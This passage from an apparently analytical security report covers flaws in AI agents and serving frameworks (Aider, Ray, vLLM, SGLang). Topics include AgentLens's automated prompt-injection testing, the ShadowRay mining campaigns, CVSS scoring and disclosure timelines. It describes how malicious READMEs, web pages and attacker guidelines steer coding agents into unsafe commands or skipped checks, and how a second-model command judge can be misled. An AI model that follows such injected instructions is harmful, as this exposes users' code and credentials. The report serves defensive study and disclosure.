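*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of search. It reads an agent's source code and maps its components, known weaknesses and built-in defences. It then traces routes from outside input to dangerous operations and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to write test attacks along each route, over up to five conversation turns. It reports a flaw only if the attack works when the agent runs, and security experts check the findings by hand.

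AgentLens followed 70 routes in five open-source agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code) and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have CVE identifiers. AgentLens also found 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow, while AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that attacks with single prompts, found three. Agent Audit, which analyzes code without running it, found none that the researchers could confirm.

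These counts do not measure how many flaws AgentLens missed, because nobody knows how many the agents contain. Lv and colleagues therefore tested it on 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. AgentLens found 15 (75%) and reported no false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 alone found none in one run and two in each of two others, so the model was not simply remembering published CVEs. AgentLens would probably find a smaller share of an arbitrary set of flaws, because the researchers chose ones that they could reproduce on Linux and that had clear consequences.

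Some of the 12 CVEs are vulnerabilities only in a broad sense. In two of them, an attacker's coding guidelines led the agent to write insecure database code, which does no harm until someone uses it. In another, an instruction in the user's own request made Aider skip the project's automatic checks.

### Is running code the purpose of the product?

Makers of agents often respond to such reports by saying that the product is meant to run code. Lee and colleagues left several issues out of their 15 because the makers considered them intended behaviour. In June, Microsoft (2026) agreed that agents' ability to read files, browse and run commands is "exactly what makes them useful".

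The argument does not apply to vLLM, Semantic Kernel or LangChain's maths component. Their users wanted, respectively, a structured tool call, a narrower search and the answer to a maths problem, none of which requires general code execution. Developers used an interpreter only because it was a convenient way to write the feature.

It fits coding agents better, since a developer who asks for a test run wants the agent to run commands. That does not mean a stranger's web page should be able to trigger them. When an agent asks for approval or is restricted to the project folder, its makers have set a limit, and a way around that limit is a flaw by their own standard. Likewise, once Langflow let operators forbid custom code, a way around that setting became a flaw.

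By default, one of the eight coding agents ran commands without asking. Its makers can fairly say that this works as intended, but the default exposes users who never chose it.

According to Lee and colleagues, the makers reject reports mainly on the grounds that the user starts the attack by having the agent open the malicious material. That would be reasonable if opening it were reckless, but programmers routinely search the web and download other people's code.

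Microsoft did not use this defence for its own product. In June, it described how a malicious page opened by an agent could have led to code execution through AutoGen Studio, its tool for building agents. The vulnerable component accepted connections only from the same machine, but an agent running on that machine could reach it. Microsoft fixed the problem before the component appeared in any packaged release, and concluded that control services like this one need a login and isolation even when only local programs can connect.

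### What each remedy leaves open

When a program needs only data from a model, strict parsing prevents the output from running as code, with almost no effect on users. vLLM's parser could have used a JSON decoder, or a Python function that accepts only plain values such as numbers and lists. Developers still have to limit the size and nesting of the input, because Python's documentation warns that certain small inputs can crash this function.

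Formulas, filters and database queries need an interpreter, but it should be able to do very little. A short list of permitted operations is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Having SQLite block particular actions is safer still, because the check does not depend on how the model words the query. Python is a poor starting point because its objects give access to so many other objects that developers have repeatedly failed to block every route.

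Products that must run arbitrary commands need a sandbox, which limits the damage regardless of what the model writes. A sandbox does not protect its own contents, which for a coding agent usually include source code and often some credentials. One of the eight coding agents used Linux's seccomp feature to block its commands from using the network. This makes theft much harder, but Lee and colleagues point out that it also blocks legitimate network use. A list of permitted addresses would be a better compromise, though someone has to maintain it. The container for vLLM's optional Python tool shares the host's network by default, which can undo the benefit of sandboxing.

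Human approval depends on the program asking at the right moment and the person understanding the question. In one of the Aider flaws, a malicious README file presented an internal cloud address as a source of documentation. Aider asked the user to confirm the request but did not check where the address led, and few people would have recognised it. Two of the eight coding agents asked for approval whenever a command contained special characters. This rule is crude and hard to get around, but it interrupts users more often, and people who are asked constantly tend to approve without reading. Having a second model judge each command avoids the interruptions, but an attacker's text may mislead that model as well.

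Approval therefore works best when the agent runs in a sandbox and needs permission only for the few actions that have effects outside it, such as publishing a package or sending files to a new address. A developer who gets three of these requests a day has time to read them.

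## Ray and vLLM's internal ports: disputed flaws and conflicting severity ratings

Ray runs users' Python programs on a cluster of machines, so its developers can argue more credibly than most that running code is the purpose of their product. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, left it to network operators to decide who could submit programs, and security researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023.

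### A cluster that runs any job it receives

Developers monitor a Ray cluster through its dashboard, a web page. The dashboard's server also accepts jobs, which are commands that Ray runs on the cluster's machines. Ray had no login until November 2025, so anyone who could connect to the dashboard could run code on the cluster. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* credits the discovery to Bishop Fox, a security company, in August 2023, and dates the first attacks to September. The CVE became public on 28 November. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) rates its severity at 9.8.

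The public records describe the cause poorly. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* attributes the flaw to insufficient input validation, and NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) lists it as server-side request forgery, but an attacker only needs to submit an ordinary job. Checking what a job contains would not help, because Ray has to accept arbitrary code. NVD's description also names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. Ray had no login before 2.52.0, so the versions in between were open in the same way, and their operators could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

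### Anyscale's defence

Anyscale replied two days after the CVE appeared, in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). The company argued that anyone who can send a request to the dashboard can already run code on the cluster by design, so a flaw in the dashboard gives them no extra power. It therefore called all five reported flaws "bugs" and had fixed four of them. It did not consider the missing login a vulnerability "or even a bug". It said that Ray's security boundary lay outside the cluster and that operators had to keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster.

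The company had considered adding a login but decided against it, fearing that users would rely on it and neglect the network controls that actually protected them. It still promised to add one in a future release, as an extra layer of defence.

The argument about extra power is a good reason not to treat every route from the dashboard to code execution as a separate emergency. But it assumes that everyone who can reach the dashboard should be able to run code, which is the point in dispute. A company network usually includes people and programs that should not have access to the GPU cluster.

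MITRE marked the CVE as disputed, which leaves the record in place with the vendor's objection in its description. Avi Lumelsky and Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security, the company that reported ShadowMQ, argue against Anyscale in *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025). They accept that Ray's behaviour is safe on a trusted network, but object that users often ignore the warning and that, without a patch, users have no version to upgrade to.

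### Attacks on exposed clusters

In March 2024 Oligo reported a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which attackers used the job interface to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets and data from AI workloads. Oligo has said "thousands" both for the servers it saw exposed and for those attackers had taken over, so the number of victims is unclear.

In early November 2025 the company found a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. They kept their malware on GitLab until GitLab removed it on 5 November, then moved to GitHub. When GitHub removed that copy on 17 November, they created another the same day.

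The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to spread their programs to every machine in a cluster. They also hid the theft of GPU time. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Lumelsky and Elbaz estimate that an NVIDIA A100 GPU costs $3 to $4 an hour in the cloud, so a weekend's use of 16 of them would cost the owner between $2,304 and $3,072. Several groups competed for the same machines and shut down each other's miners, sometimes along with the owner's work. Comments left in the attackers' code suggested that a language model had written parts of it.

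Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised, without saying how many. Ray's growing popularity probably explains part of the increase. Even so, the count weakens Anyscale's reason for withholding a login, which was that it would give operators a false sense of security. If many operators put servers with no login on the open internet, a false sense of security could hardly have made them much more careless, and a login would have kept strangers out.

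### A login, two years later

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added the promised token authentication. Each cluster has one secret token, and Ray's components reject requests without it. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that the feature would "ship as an opt-out", but it shipped turned off and was still off by default in August 2026. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on for new clusters that a Python script starts on one machine, and 2.61 extends this to all clusters. From 2.61, Ray will not start a cluster's main machine without a token unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication.

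The token provides modest protection. All users of a cluster share it, so it cannot give them different rights. It never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator sets up encryption. Ray's security page therefore describes the token as an addition to a controlled network, "not an alternative". This addresses the worry Anyscale had in 2023 while Ray still offers users a login.

Researchers disputed the default as well. On the day Ray 2.52.0 came out, VulnCheck assigned CVE-2025-34351 because the new login was off by default, and rated the flaw 9.3 in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. VulnCheck withdrew the CVE six days later at MITRE's request. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, it was withdrawn because the issue was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and because the number conflicted with an existing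 CVE from 2023. The second reason is stronger, since both CVEs cover the same missing login. The first would also apply to the 2023 CVE, which remains published.

Anyscale did accept another flaw fixed in the same release. Ray had tried to stop web pages from sending jobs to a copy of Ray on a developer's machine by checking for a sign that a request came from a browser. Firefox and Safari let a page change that sign (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*). The finders combined this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat the attacker's website and the developer's machine as the same site. A developer who only opened a malicious page or loaded a malicious advertisement could end up running the attacker's commands.

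By Anyscale's own reasoning this was a vulnerability, because it gave power to someone outside the trusted network. It also shows that a network boundary can be weak protection. The attacker never had to join the network, because the developer's browser was already on it and would run code from a malicious page. Microsoft came to a similar conclusion about AutoGen Studio, which an attacker could have reached through an agent on the same machine. A token stops the attack on Ray because the malicious page cannot read it.

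CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to act. Anyscale then advised users to upgrade, enable token authentication and restrict network access as tightly as their workloads allow.

Vendors can also enforce the boundary themselves. Red Hat applies network isolation to Ray clusters by default in version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI workloads. This probably protects against careless deployment better than another warning in the documentation would, but it helps only those who run Ray through such a platform.

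### An address setting that vLLM ignored

Like Ray, vLLM relies on operators to isolate the traffic between its machines. CVE-2025-47277, published in May 2025, was a flaw in one of the tools it provided for this.

The flaw was in PyNcclPipe, an optional part of vLLM's older V0 engine that moves the KV cache between machines. The cached data travels between GPUs, while short control messages, which used pickle, go through the machines' CPUs. An option called --kv-ip was supposed to set the address on which vLLM would receive these messages, so that operators could keep them on a private network. According to MITRE's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025), vLLM passed this address to TCPStore, a PyTorch component for sharing small pieces of data between processes, but TCPStore uses the address only to make connections and always listens on every network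 interface. Anyone who could reach the machine through any of those interfaces could therefore send it a pickle message.

The flaw affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4. In 0.8.5 the maintainers forced TCPStore to listen only on the chosen address.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) lists four conditions, all of which must hold for an operator to be affected:

1. The operator runs the V0 engine, which was the default only before version 0.8.0.
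2. The operator uses PyNcclPipe in one of the affected versions.
3. The machine is connected to some network besides the isolated one that vLLM's machines share.
4. The operator relies on --kv-ip to keep out data from untrusted networks.

Few deployments are likely to have met all four. The documentation calls for an isolated network, and an operator whose firewall blocked the port was safe whatever the option did. One could therefore argue, as Anyscale did about Ray, that the flaw harmed only people who had skipped the real protection.

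But Ray behaved as its documentation described, and an operator who read it knew that the port was open to anyone on the network. vLLM's behavior contradicted its documentation. Its *Security Guide* listed --kv-ip among the settings that control communication between machines and gave the default as localhost, which other machines cannot reach. An operator who set the option to a private address was following the instruction to isolate the network, but vLLM opened the port on all network interfaces without a warning. Requiring operators to isolate the network is fair only if the settings provided for isolation work.

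The maintainers evidently agreed, since they published an advisory and changed the code. The vLLM guide now warns that PyTorch listens on all interfaces by default, even when vLLM runs on a single machine, and tells operators to block every port except the API server's.

### Critical or Moderate?

The project's advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8, in the critical range. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* puts that score beside its own:

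| | vLLM's advisory | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Any network | Adjacent network |
| Difficulty of attack | Low | High |
| Login needed | No | No |
| Harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for all three | High for all three |
| Score | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Severity label | Critical | Moderate |

The two raters agree about the harm and disagree only about how an attacker would cause it. Red Hat justifies its rating by saying that the port belongs inside a secured cluster, that the documentation makes this clear, and that few people use the feature.

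The project's score fits the CVSS rules better. Under the CVSS 3.1 specification, raters should assume that the software is in the vulnerable configuration, however unusual, and a port open on every interface accepts connections from beyond the neighbouring network. Red Hat's label is more useful for deciding what to fix first, because it takes into account how rarely the conditions occur. But an operator with a V0 cluster on two networks who read only "Moderate" would have underestimated a flaw that gave strangers control of the machine.

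The vLLM maintainers have also been inconsistent. They scored CVE-2025-30165, the pickle flaw from the ShadowMQ series, at 8.0, although it too affected only the V0 engine running on several machines. vLLM's *Security Policy* puts code execution that requires an advanced set-up, such as several machines, in the High category, with scores from 7.0 to 8.9. The 9.8 score is above that range, though the policy may be newer than both advisories.

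### How the formula reaches 9.8

CVSS 3.1 adds a number for how easy the attack is (exploitability) to a number for how much harm it does (impact), then rounds up to one decimal place. The formula changes slightly when the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable program.

Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by four factors:

- Attacker's position: 0.85 for any network and 0.62 for an adjacent one.
- Difficulty: 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high.
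- Prior access: 0.85 if none and 0.62 for a basic account.
- Action by a victim: 0.85 if none and 0.62 if the attack needs one.

Raters score the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if none. The impact score is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)).

For a flaw that gives a stranger on any network full control, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44), or about 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Intruder lists the same two components for the Ray flaw, rounded to 3.9 and 5.9. Changing one or two inputs at a time gives these results:

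| Flaw | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control, any network | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| Full control, adjacent network | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
| Full control, adjacent network, difficult attack | 1.62 | 5.87 | 7.5 |
| Loss of availability alone, any network | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Loss of availability alone, any network, basic account needed | 2.84 | 3.60 | 6.5 |

Requiring the attacker to be on an adjacent network lowers the score by one point, and Red Hat's judgement that the attack is difficult lowers it by another 1.3. The formula also adds less for each further kind of harm. Loss of availability alone scores 3.60 of a possible 5.87, so letting the attacker also steal and alter everything on the server adds only 2.28.

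As a result, Red Hat gives code execution through vLLM's port the same score as a flaw that only causes an outage. For example, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48956* also gives a score of 7.5 to the flaw that lets an oversized header exhaust a vLLM server's memory. Red Hat labels that flaw "Important", the level above Moderate, because one request from an unauthenticated attacker can stop the whole service. The code-execution flaw has a lower label because Red Hat also considers how many people are exposed, which the scoring formula ignores.

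Scores can also differ because raters use different versions of CVSS. The Llama Stack flaw from the ShadowMQ series, CVE-2024-50050, has published scores of 6.3 and 9.3. CVSS version 4 gives 9.3 to a flaw that lets an unauthenticated remote attacker take full control, as in VulnCheck's withdrawn record for Ray, so that score corresponds to 9.8 in version 3.1. The 6.3 probably reflects a real disagreement about severity. A rater can reach it in version 3.1 by assuming that the attacker needs a basic account and does only limited harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but that is difficult to reconcile with running arbitrary code on the server.

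### An outage that is both High and Moderate

vLLM's *Security Policy*, which also lets the maintainers warn selected vendors privately a few days before a release, puts denial of service in its Moderate category and gives that category a range of 4.0 to 6.9. The arithmetic does not allow this for the worst cases. If a stranger on any network can easily make the server unavailable, the score is 7.5. OSV's *CVE-2025-48956* (2025) accordingly rates the oversized-header flaw 7.5 and High, so by its number the flaw belongs one category above the one its description puts it in.

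A single limit on the attack or its impact brings an outage's score back into the Moderate range. The score is 6.5 if the attacker needs a basic account, must be on an adjacent network or depends on a victim's action. It is 5.9 if the attack is difficult, and 5.3 if the rater judges the loss of availability to be low. The raters gave the GRIEF starvation flaw a 5.3.

NixOS's *vLLM Affected by Unauthenticated OOM Denial of Service* shows how much one such judgement can change a rating. The flaw let a caller exhaust the server's memory by requesting an unlimited number of alternative answers. The title describes the attack as unauthenticated, but the 6.5 rating assumes the attacker has basic access. If no access were needed, the score would be 7.5. The title and the rating cannot both be right, though there is no evidence that the raters chose the input to fit the policy.

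Red Hat's severity ratings for vLLM outages also vary. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48944* rates a flaw Moderate because it "does not impact system availability", meaning that the operating system keeps running, although a malformed request crashes vLLM. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* rates as Important a crash that stops the service for every client until the worker restarts. The Important rating better reflects what the operator loses, since a working operating system is of little use on a machine bought to run vLLM if vLLM is down.

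vLLM's policy does have a sensible motive. An outage usually ends with a restart and an upgrade, whereas an intruder may keep the stolen credentials, so it is reasonable to fix code execution first. But the policy would be clearer if it ranked flaws by type of harm and did not attach score ranges that the formula contradicts.

### What advisories tell an AI operator

Advisories are most useful when they describe the affected set-up. According to the CVE record for vLLM's port, the flaw affects only users of PyNcclPipe with the V0 engine, so most readers can tell that they are unaffected. The Ray record gives two version numbers and the vendor's objection, but operators have to work out for themselves whether the dashboard is reachable, which determines whether they are exposed.

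They give much less information about what an intruder could take. Neither of those records mentions model weights, although someone running code with the engine's privileges could normally read them. Under CVSS, stealing weights counts as high harm to confidentiality, the same as stealing other sensitive files. But the weights may be the main asset of a company that trained its own model, whereas those of a public model are worth nothing to a thief.

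The theft of GPU capacity fits CVSS even less well. A miner that uses idle GPUs barely affects availability, reveals no data and may change no files that matter, yet it costs the owner money every hour. The score is high anyway because an attacker who can run a miner can usually do worse, but operators would learn to check their GPU bills from Oligo's account of the campaigns, not from the score. Similarly, Help Net Security's report on the LiteLLM preview flaw names provider credentials and connected systems as targets, which matter more to a gateway's owner than the machine itself.

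Leakage of prompt data may be the most underrated of these harms. When users share a KV cache, a prompt that begins like an earlier one gets its first output token sooner. An attacker can therefore guess how another user's prompt began and time the reply to check the guess. The vLLM guide, which tracks this as CVE-2025-46570, cites research in which response times separated right guesses from wrong ones almost perfectly when the shared opening was only eight tokens long. A correct guess can reveal, for example, that somebody recently asked about a named patient.

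vLLM's *Security Policy* gives side channels, the class to which this attack belongs, as an example of Low severity. That is fair for a public chatbot and probably too low for a hospital. Applications can add a secret value called cache_salt to each request, so that only requests with the same value share cached text. vLLM does not do this by default because it reduces the savings from the cache.

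### What to read besides the score

Ray's job interface and vLLM's PyNcclPipe port both score 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1, with identical ratings for every input. Their scores from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, differ by a factor of more than 400. CVELogic's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives the Ray flaw 92.19%, while Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-47277 vllm* gives the vLLM flaw about 0.2%, based on data from 2025. The difference makes sense because attackers have repeatedly exploited the Ray flaw and can find exposed servers by scanning, whereas hardly anyone runs the set-up that the vLLM flaw requires.

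EPSS is trained on observed attacks, mostly on the internet, so a low score is weak evidence about the risk from an intruder who is already inside a company's network and looking for a way onto the GPU machines. The KEV catalogue lists a flaw only after an attack, so an operator who waited for a listing would have left Ray's browser flaw unpatched for almost nine months after Anyscale published the fix. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* gives the flaw 9.4 under CVSS version 4, a score based on what the flaw allows rather than on observed attacks.

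For most flaws, then, the first step is to find out whether the affected feature is on and who can reach it. Trying to connect to the port from outside the cluster is a more reliable test of access than reading the documentation, as the ignored --kv-ip option shows. Access also has to be rechecked over time, since a second flaw can remove a barrier, as one in Starlette did for LiteLLM.

Operators can also adjust the score under CVSS 3.1 by multiplying the value for each kind of harm by 1.5 where that harm matters most to them, or by 0.5 where it matters little. For a company whose product stops when its vLLM server does, the availability value of the oversized-header flaw rises from 0.56 to 0.84. This brings the impact to 5.39 and raises the score from 7.5 to 9.3. A research group that can restart its server at any time could halve the value, and the same flaw would score 5.7.

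## How vLLM and SGLang handle reported flaws

Operators can adjust a score or test a port only after someone publishes the flaw. How soon that happens, and whether a fix comes with it, depends largely on who answers the finder's first report. vLLM has a named team to answer these reports. SGLang's maintainers fixed several serious flaws in 2026, but they did not reply to CERT/CC in any of the five SGLang cases it published between March and July.

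### Private and public fixes in vLLM

vLLM accepts private reports through GitHub, and vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* lists the four people who handle them. They check each report, work out a fix with the other maintainers, draft the advisory with the finder, and publish it with a release that contains the fix. Two of the four were using Red Hat email addresses in August 2025. Red Hat sells products that contain vLLM, so it has a commercial reason to pay for this work. Most open-source projects have no such backer.

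Under the current vLLM policy, maintainers fix Critical and High flaws in a private copy of the code and warn a group of outside organisations before publishing. They fix Moderate and Low flaws in public pull requests, reasoning that these flaws don't let attackers run code or steal much data, and that people review and adopt public fixes sooner. They can make exceptions, for example when attackers are already using a flaw.

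The advance warning is a private email, typically sent a few days before the release. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) initially opened the scheme only to distributors of open-source operating systems. Organisations that use vLLM can now apply too if they have a large deployment, an established security team or a record of regular contributions. Wider membership helps companies that patch their own copies for many customers, but it also means that more people could leak a flaw before small operators know about it. The maintainers can remove members who publish early.

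Most denial-of-service flaws count as Moderate, so the maintainers usually fix them in the open. This makes practical sense because about half of the project's 50 or so advisories describe only an outage, and running an embargo for each would take the four team members away from worse flaws. A public fix also gets more reviewers, who may notice if it is incomplete.

A pull request that fixes a crash usually shows what causes it, so anyone watching the project can attack every released version from the day the request opens until operators install the next release. The team's procedure is to keep the time between the first public information and the release as short as possible, but a public pull request starts that period as soon as it opens.

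vLLM users may have waited nearly seven weeks for one fix to be accepted, while attackers could read both the exploit and the proposed fix. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3407* (2026), published on 13 July, describes a denial of service in vLLM 0.19.0 with a public exploit and a fix still awaiting acceptance. This appears to be the GRIEF starvation flaw, whose CVE dates from 26 May. The wait could have been shorter, because OSV may have copied the May wording without checking whether it was still true.

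Public fixes seem reasonable for outages that only a company's own users can cause. They are harder to defend for a flaw like the oversized header, which let any stranger stop a server with one request. The policy is also unclear about such flaws, because it calls for a private fix based on their score but a public one based on their description.

Maintainers also have to choose early between a private and a public fix, when they may not yet know how much harm the flaw can do. If they mistake an out-of-bounds write for an ordinary crash, a public fix shows attackers a possible way to run code. When a crash involves corrupted memory, it is safer to keep the fix private until somebody has ruled out code execution.

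### Five weeks without a reply

The best documented of CERT/CC's SGLang cases is VU#665416. On 4 February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud security company, found that two optional SGLang features unpickled messages from anyone who could connect, as in the ShadowMQ flaws. One feature generates images and video, and the other moves the encoding of images and similar input to separate machines. Ordinary text-only servers were not affected.

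Stepansky reported the flaws to SGLang through GitHub and to CERT/CC on the same day. CERT/CC opened a case on 9 February and invited the maintainers to join it. The next day it confirmed 26 March as the publication date, 45 days after the case opened. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, although it can move the date.

The maintainers did not reply. CERT/CC wrote to them directly on 17 February. On 23 February it assigned two CVEs and planned to ask CISA for help. In early March, Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC wrote a patch and sent it to the project through a second GitHub advisory. He also found a third flaw, CVE-2026-3989, in a script that replays the records SGLang saves after a crash.

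Cullen's patch made the image-generation service listen only on its own machine unless the operator chose another address, which would have stopped remote attacks on it by default. SGLang already had a setting for the address but ignored it, and vLLM had the same bug with `--kv-ip`. The patch also replaced pickle with MessagePack but fell back on pickle when the new decoder failed, so Orca considered this change only a partial fix.

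By then Cullen had done nearly everything a coordinator can do when maintainers don't respond. A coordinator can look for other contacts, bring in a government agency, assign CVEs, write a patch and advise operators, but cannot merge a change or issue a release. Operators could have applied a similar patch by hand, but they would have had to maintain their own modified copy of SGLang.

### Publication two weeks early

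CERT/CC published its note on 12 March, two weeks before the agreed date and with no official fix available. Neither Orca nor CERT/CC explained the early publication, but the timeline makes some reasons unlikely.

Active exploitation or an especially serious threat would have justified it under CERT/CC's policy. But Orca had seen no exploitation, and CERT/CC already had a working demonstration of the attack when it confirmed the March date. A second team reported one of the same flaws to the SGLang maintainers on 10 March, but nothing suggests that Orca or CERT/CC learned of that report within a day.

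CERT/CC was probably reacting to Orca's own blog post, which the second team, Antiproof, dates to 11 March. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an embargo is effectively over once information about the flaw is public, and everyone involved should then be ready to publish any advice they have. It is less certain why Orca published first. By 11 March all three flaws had CVEs, and the maintainers had not responded to a finished patch for more than a week, so Orca most likely saw no reason to keep waiting.

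CERT/CC's guidance supports that reasoning. A reporter who cannot reach a vendor may publish alone, and CERT/CC has found that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after someone publishes a flaw or two without them. SGLang's developers did become more active. But Orca's post also included the core of a working exploit when no patch was available. Orca argued that attackers could easily write an exploit anyway. That is true of pickle flaws, but for the same reason, operators did not need to see the code to take the warning seriously.

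### What SGLang's maintainers did next

The contributor zwang86 (2026) offered a fix on 19 March, eight days after Orca's post. *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* first proposed a restricted form of pickle for all three flaws. It checks every class or function named in a message against lists of permitted and forbidden names. When a reviewer asked about speed, zwang86 measured a negligible extra 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message. The reviewer approved the change but thought the flaws were less severe than the CVEs suggested, because operators typically run such servers on a private network.

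A second reviewer, kpham-sgl, objected that attackers could get around any such list and gave an example that Claude had written. They then discussed two remedies that other engines had already adopted. zwang86 preferred MessagePack, which removes code execution itself, while kpham-sgl preferred HMAC, which SGLang could also apply wherever else it sends Python objects. They agreed to keep the restricted pickle only for the crash-replay script, which has to read files in the old format, and to fix the two network flaws separately.

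The change that SGLang merged on 27 March therefore fixed only the least dangerous of the three flaws. CERT/CC revised its note on 7 April to say that version 0.5.10 fixes all three, and GitHub Advisory Database's *SGLang's encoder parallel disaggregation system is vulnerable to unauthenticated remote code execution* (2026) lists the same version as the fix for one of the network flaws. If both are right, the developers must have made another change before that release, though the only pull request CERT/CC links is the one for the script. Operators who use either feature should test whether other machines can still reach its port.

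After the merge, Cullen thanked the developers in the public discussion and asked whether one of them would join CERT/CC's coordination platform. CERT/CC's later notes still record no contact:

| Published in 2026 | CVEs | What the flaws allow |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March (VU#665416) | 3 | Code execution through two network services and a script |
| 20 April | 1 | Code execution through a model's chat template |
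| 18 May (VU#777338) | 3 | Code execution by two routes, and writing files outside the upload folder |
| 16 July (VU#326070) | 1 | Code execution through an optional backup service |
| 30 July (VU#281278) | 6 | Code execution, theft of weights and credentials, access to internal services |

No official patch was available when CERT/CC published any of these notes. One of the six flaws that CERT/CC described on 30 July, CVE-2026-15969, lets an attacker bypass the restricted pickle's list of forbidden functions. In March, kpham-sgl had predicted this kind of bypass for a different part of SGLang.

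The maintainers were nonetheless working on the underlying problem. They added a warning about pickle to their guide for contributors and merged a fix for the chat-template flaw nine days after CERT/CC published it. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported that they had made "strides" and had begun moving the code to MessagePack. Operators could already stop using pickle between processes by changing a setting, SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, but pickle remained the default. Finishing the move will take time because Orca had counted more than 20 places where SGLang unpickled data, and MessagePack cannot directly represent some of the objects that SGLang sends.

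Their silence probably still led to a mistake in the public advisory. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) lists the image-generation mode as a condition for all three of the May flaws. Antiproof, which found them, lists a different condition for CVE-2026-7304. That flaw affects any reachable server that lets callers send code to adjust how the model chooses its next token. This feature is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. Someone who followed that recommendation and served DeepSeek-R1 as a text model could have read CERT/CC's note and wrongly concluded that the server was safe. A maintainer who reviewed the draft would probably have caught the mistake.

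Operators also had no patched release to upgrade to. GitHub Advisory Database's *SGLanG* (2026), last updated on 29 May, lists no patched version for CVE-2026-7301, another open pickle socket. For the six flaws of 30 July, CERT/CC suggested switching off pickle between processes, disabling unused endpoints and keeping SGLang away from untrusted networks. Switching off pickle does not address all six, because several do not involve it. In CVE-2026-15978, for example, a stranger can make a server that has no API keys send out its model weights.

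The lack of contact predates 2026. GitHub Advisory Database's *SGLang Remote Code Execution Vulnerability via Unsafe Deserialization in update_weights_from_tensor* (2025) records that the vendor did not respond to an early warning, yet a fixed version, 0.5.4, was available within seven weeks of publication. SGLang's developers evidently repair flaws once they are public, but nobody seems to have the job of answering private reports. vLLM's team shows that a few named people can do that job, though somebody has to pay for their time.

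### How long a flaw stays secret

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and finders cannot check whether they do. According to Orca, the flaw in SGLang's image-generation service dates from 5 November 2025. Stepansky reported it on 4 February, and Antiproof reported it independently 34 days later. Since two teams reported the same flaw within five weeks, someone who would not report it may well have found it too. Oligo had also publicly described the pattern in November and named SGLang.

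When a vendor receives a second independent report of a flaw, CERT/CC advises it to consider speeding up both the fix and publication, because the flaw is evidently easy to find. The maintainers were probably the only people who had both reports on 10 March, and they answered neither. Antiproof later worked with CERT/CC, which notified SGLang of Antiproof's other three findings on 2 April. The 45th day after that was a Sunday, and CERT/CC published the next day.

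Attackers may exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. CVE-2026-33626 was a server-side request forgery flaw in LMDeploy, which fetched images from any address a user supplied without checking where it led. The security company Sysdig ran a vulnerable copy as a honeypot, and its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. The attacker spent eight minutes trying to obtain cloud credentials and find services on the internal network, and also tried a function that disconnects the machines of an LMDeploy cluster from one another.

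The figure depends on the starting date. LMDeploy's maintainers published the advisory in their own repository on 18 April, three days before GitHub listed it centrally, and the attack came about 84 hours after that first publication. Sysdig leaves out the earlier date because nobody can easily search such advisories across projects. The later date is a fair estimate of when most people could have heard, but anyone following LMDeploy closely could have known three days earlier. The attack does show that being less popular than vLLM did not protect LMDeploy, since Sysdig had set up the decoy only shortly after the advisory appeared, but one attack on a decoy doesn't show how many real servers the attacker reached.

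### How much detail an advisory should give

Sysdig found no public exploit for the LMDeploy flaw at the time and concluded that the attacker had worked from the advisory, which named the affected file and parameter, explained the cause and quoted the vulnerable code. Sysdig argues that a language model can write an exploit when prompted with text this specific. This is plausible, although Sysdig offers no evidence that this attacker used a model.

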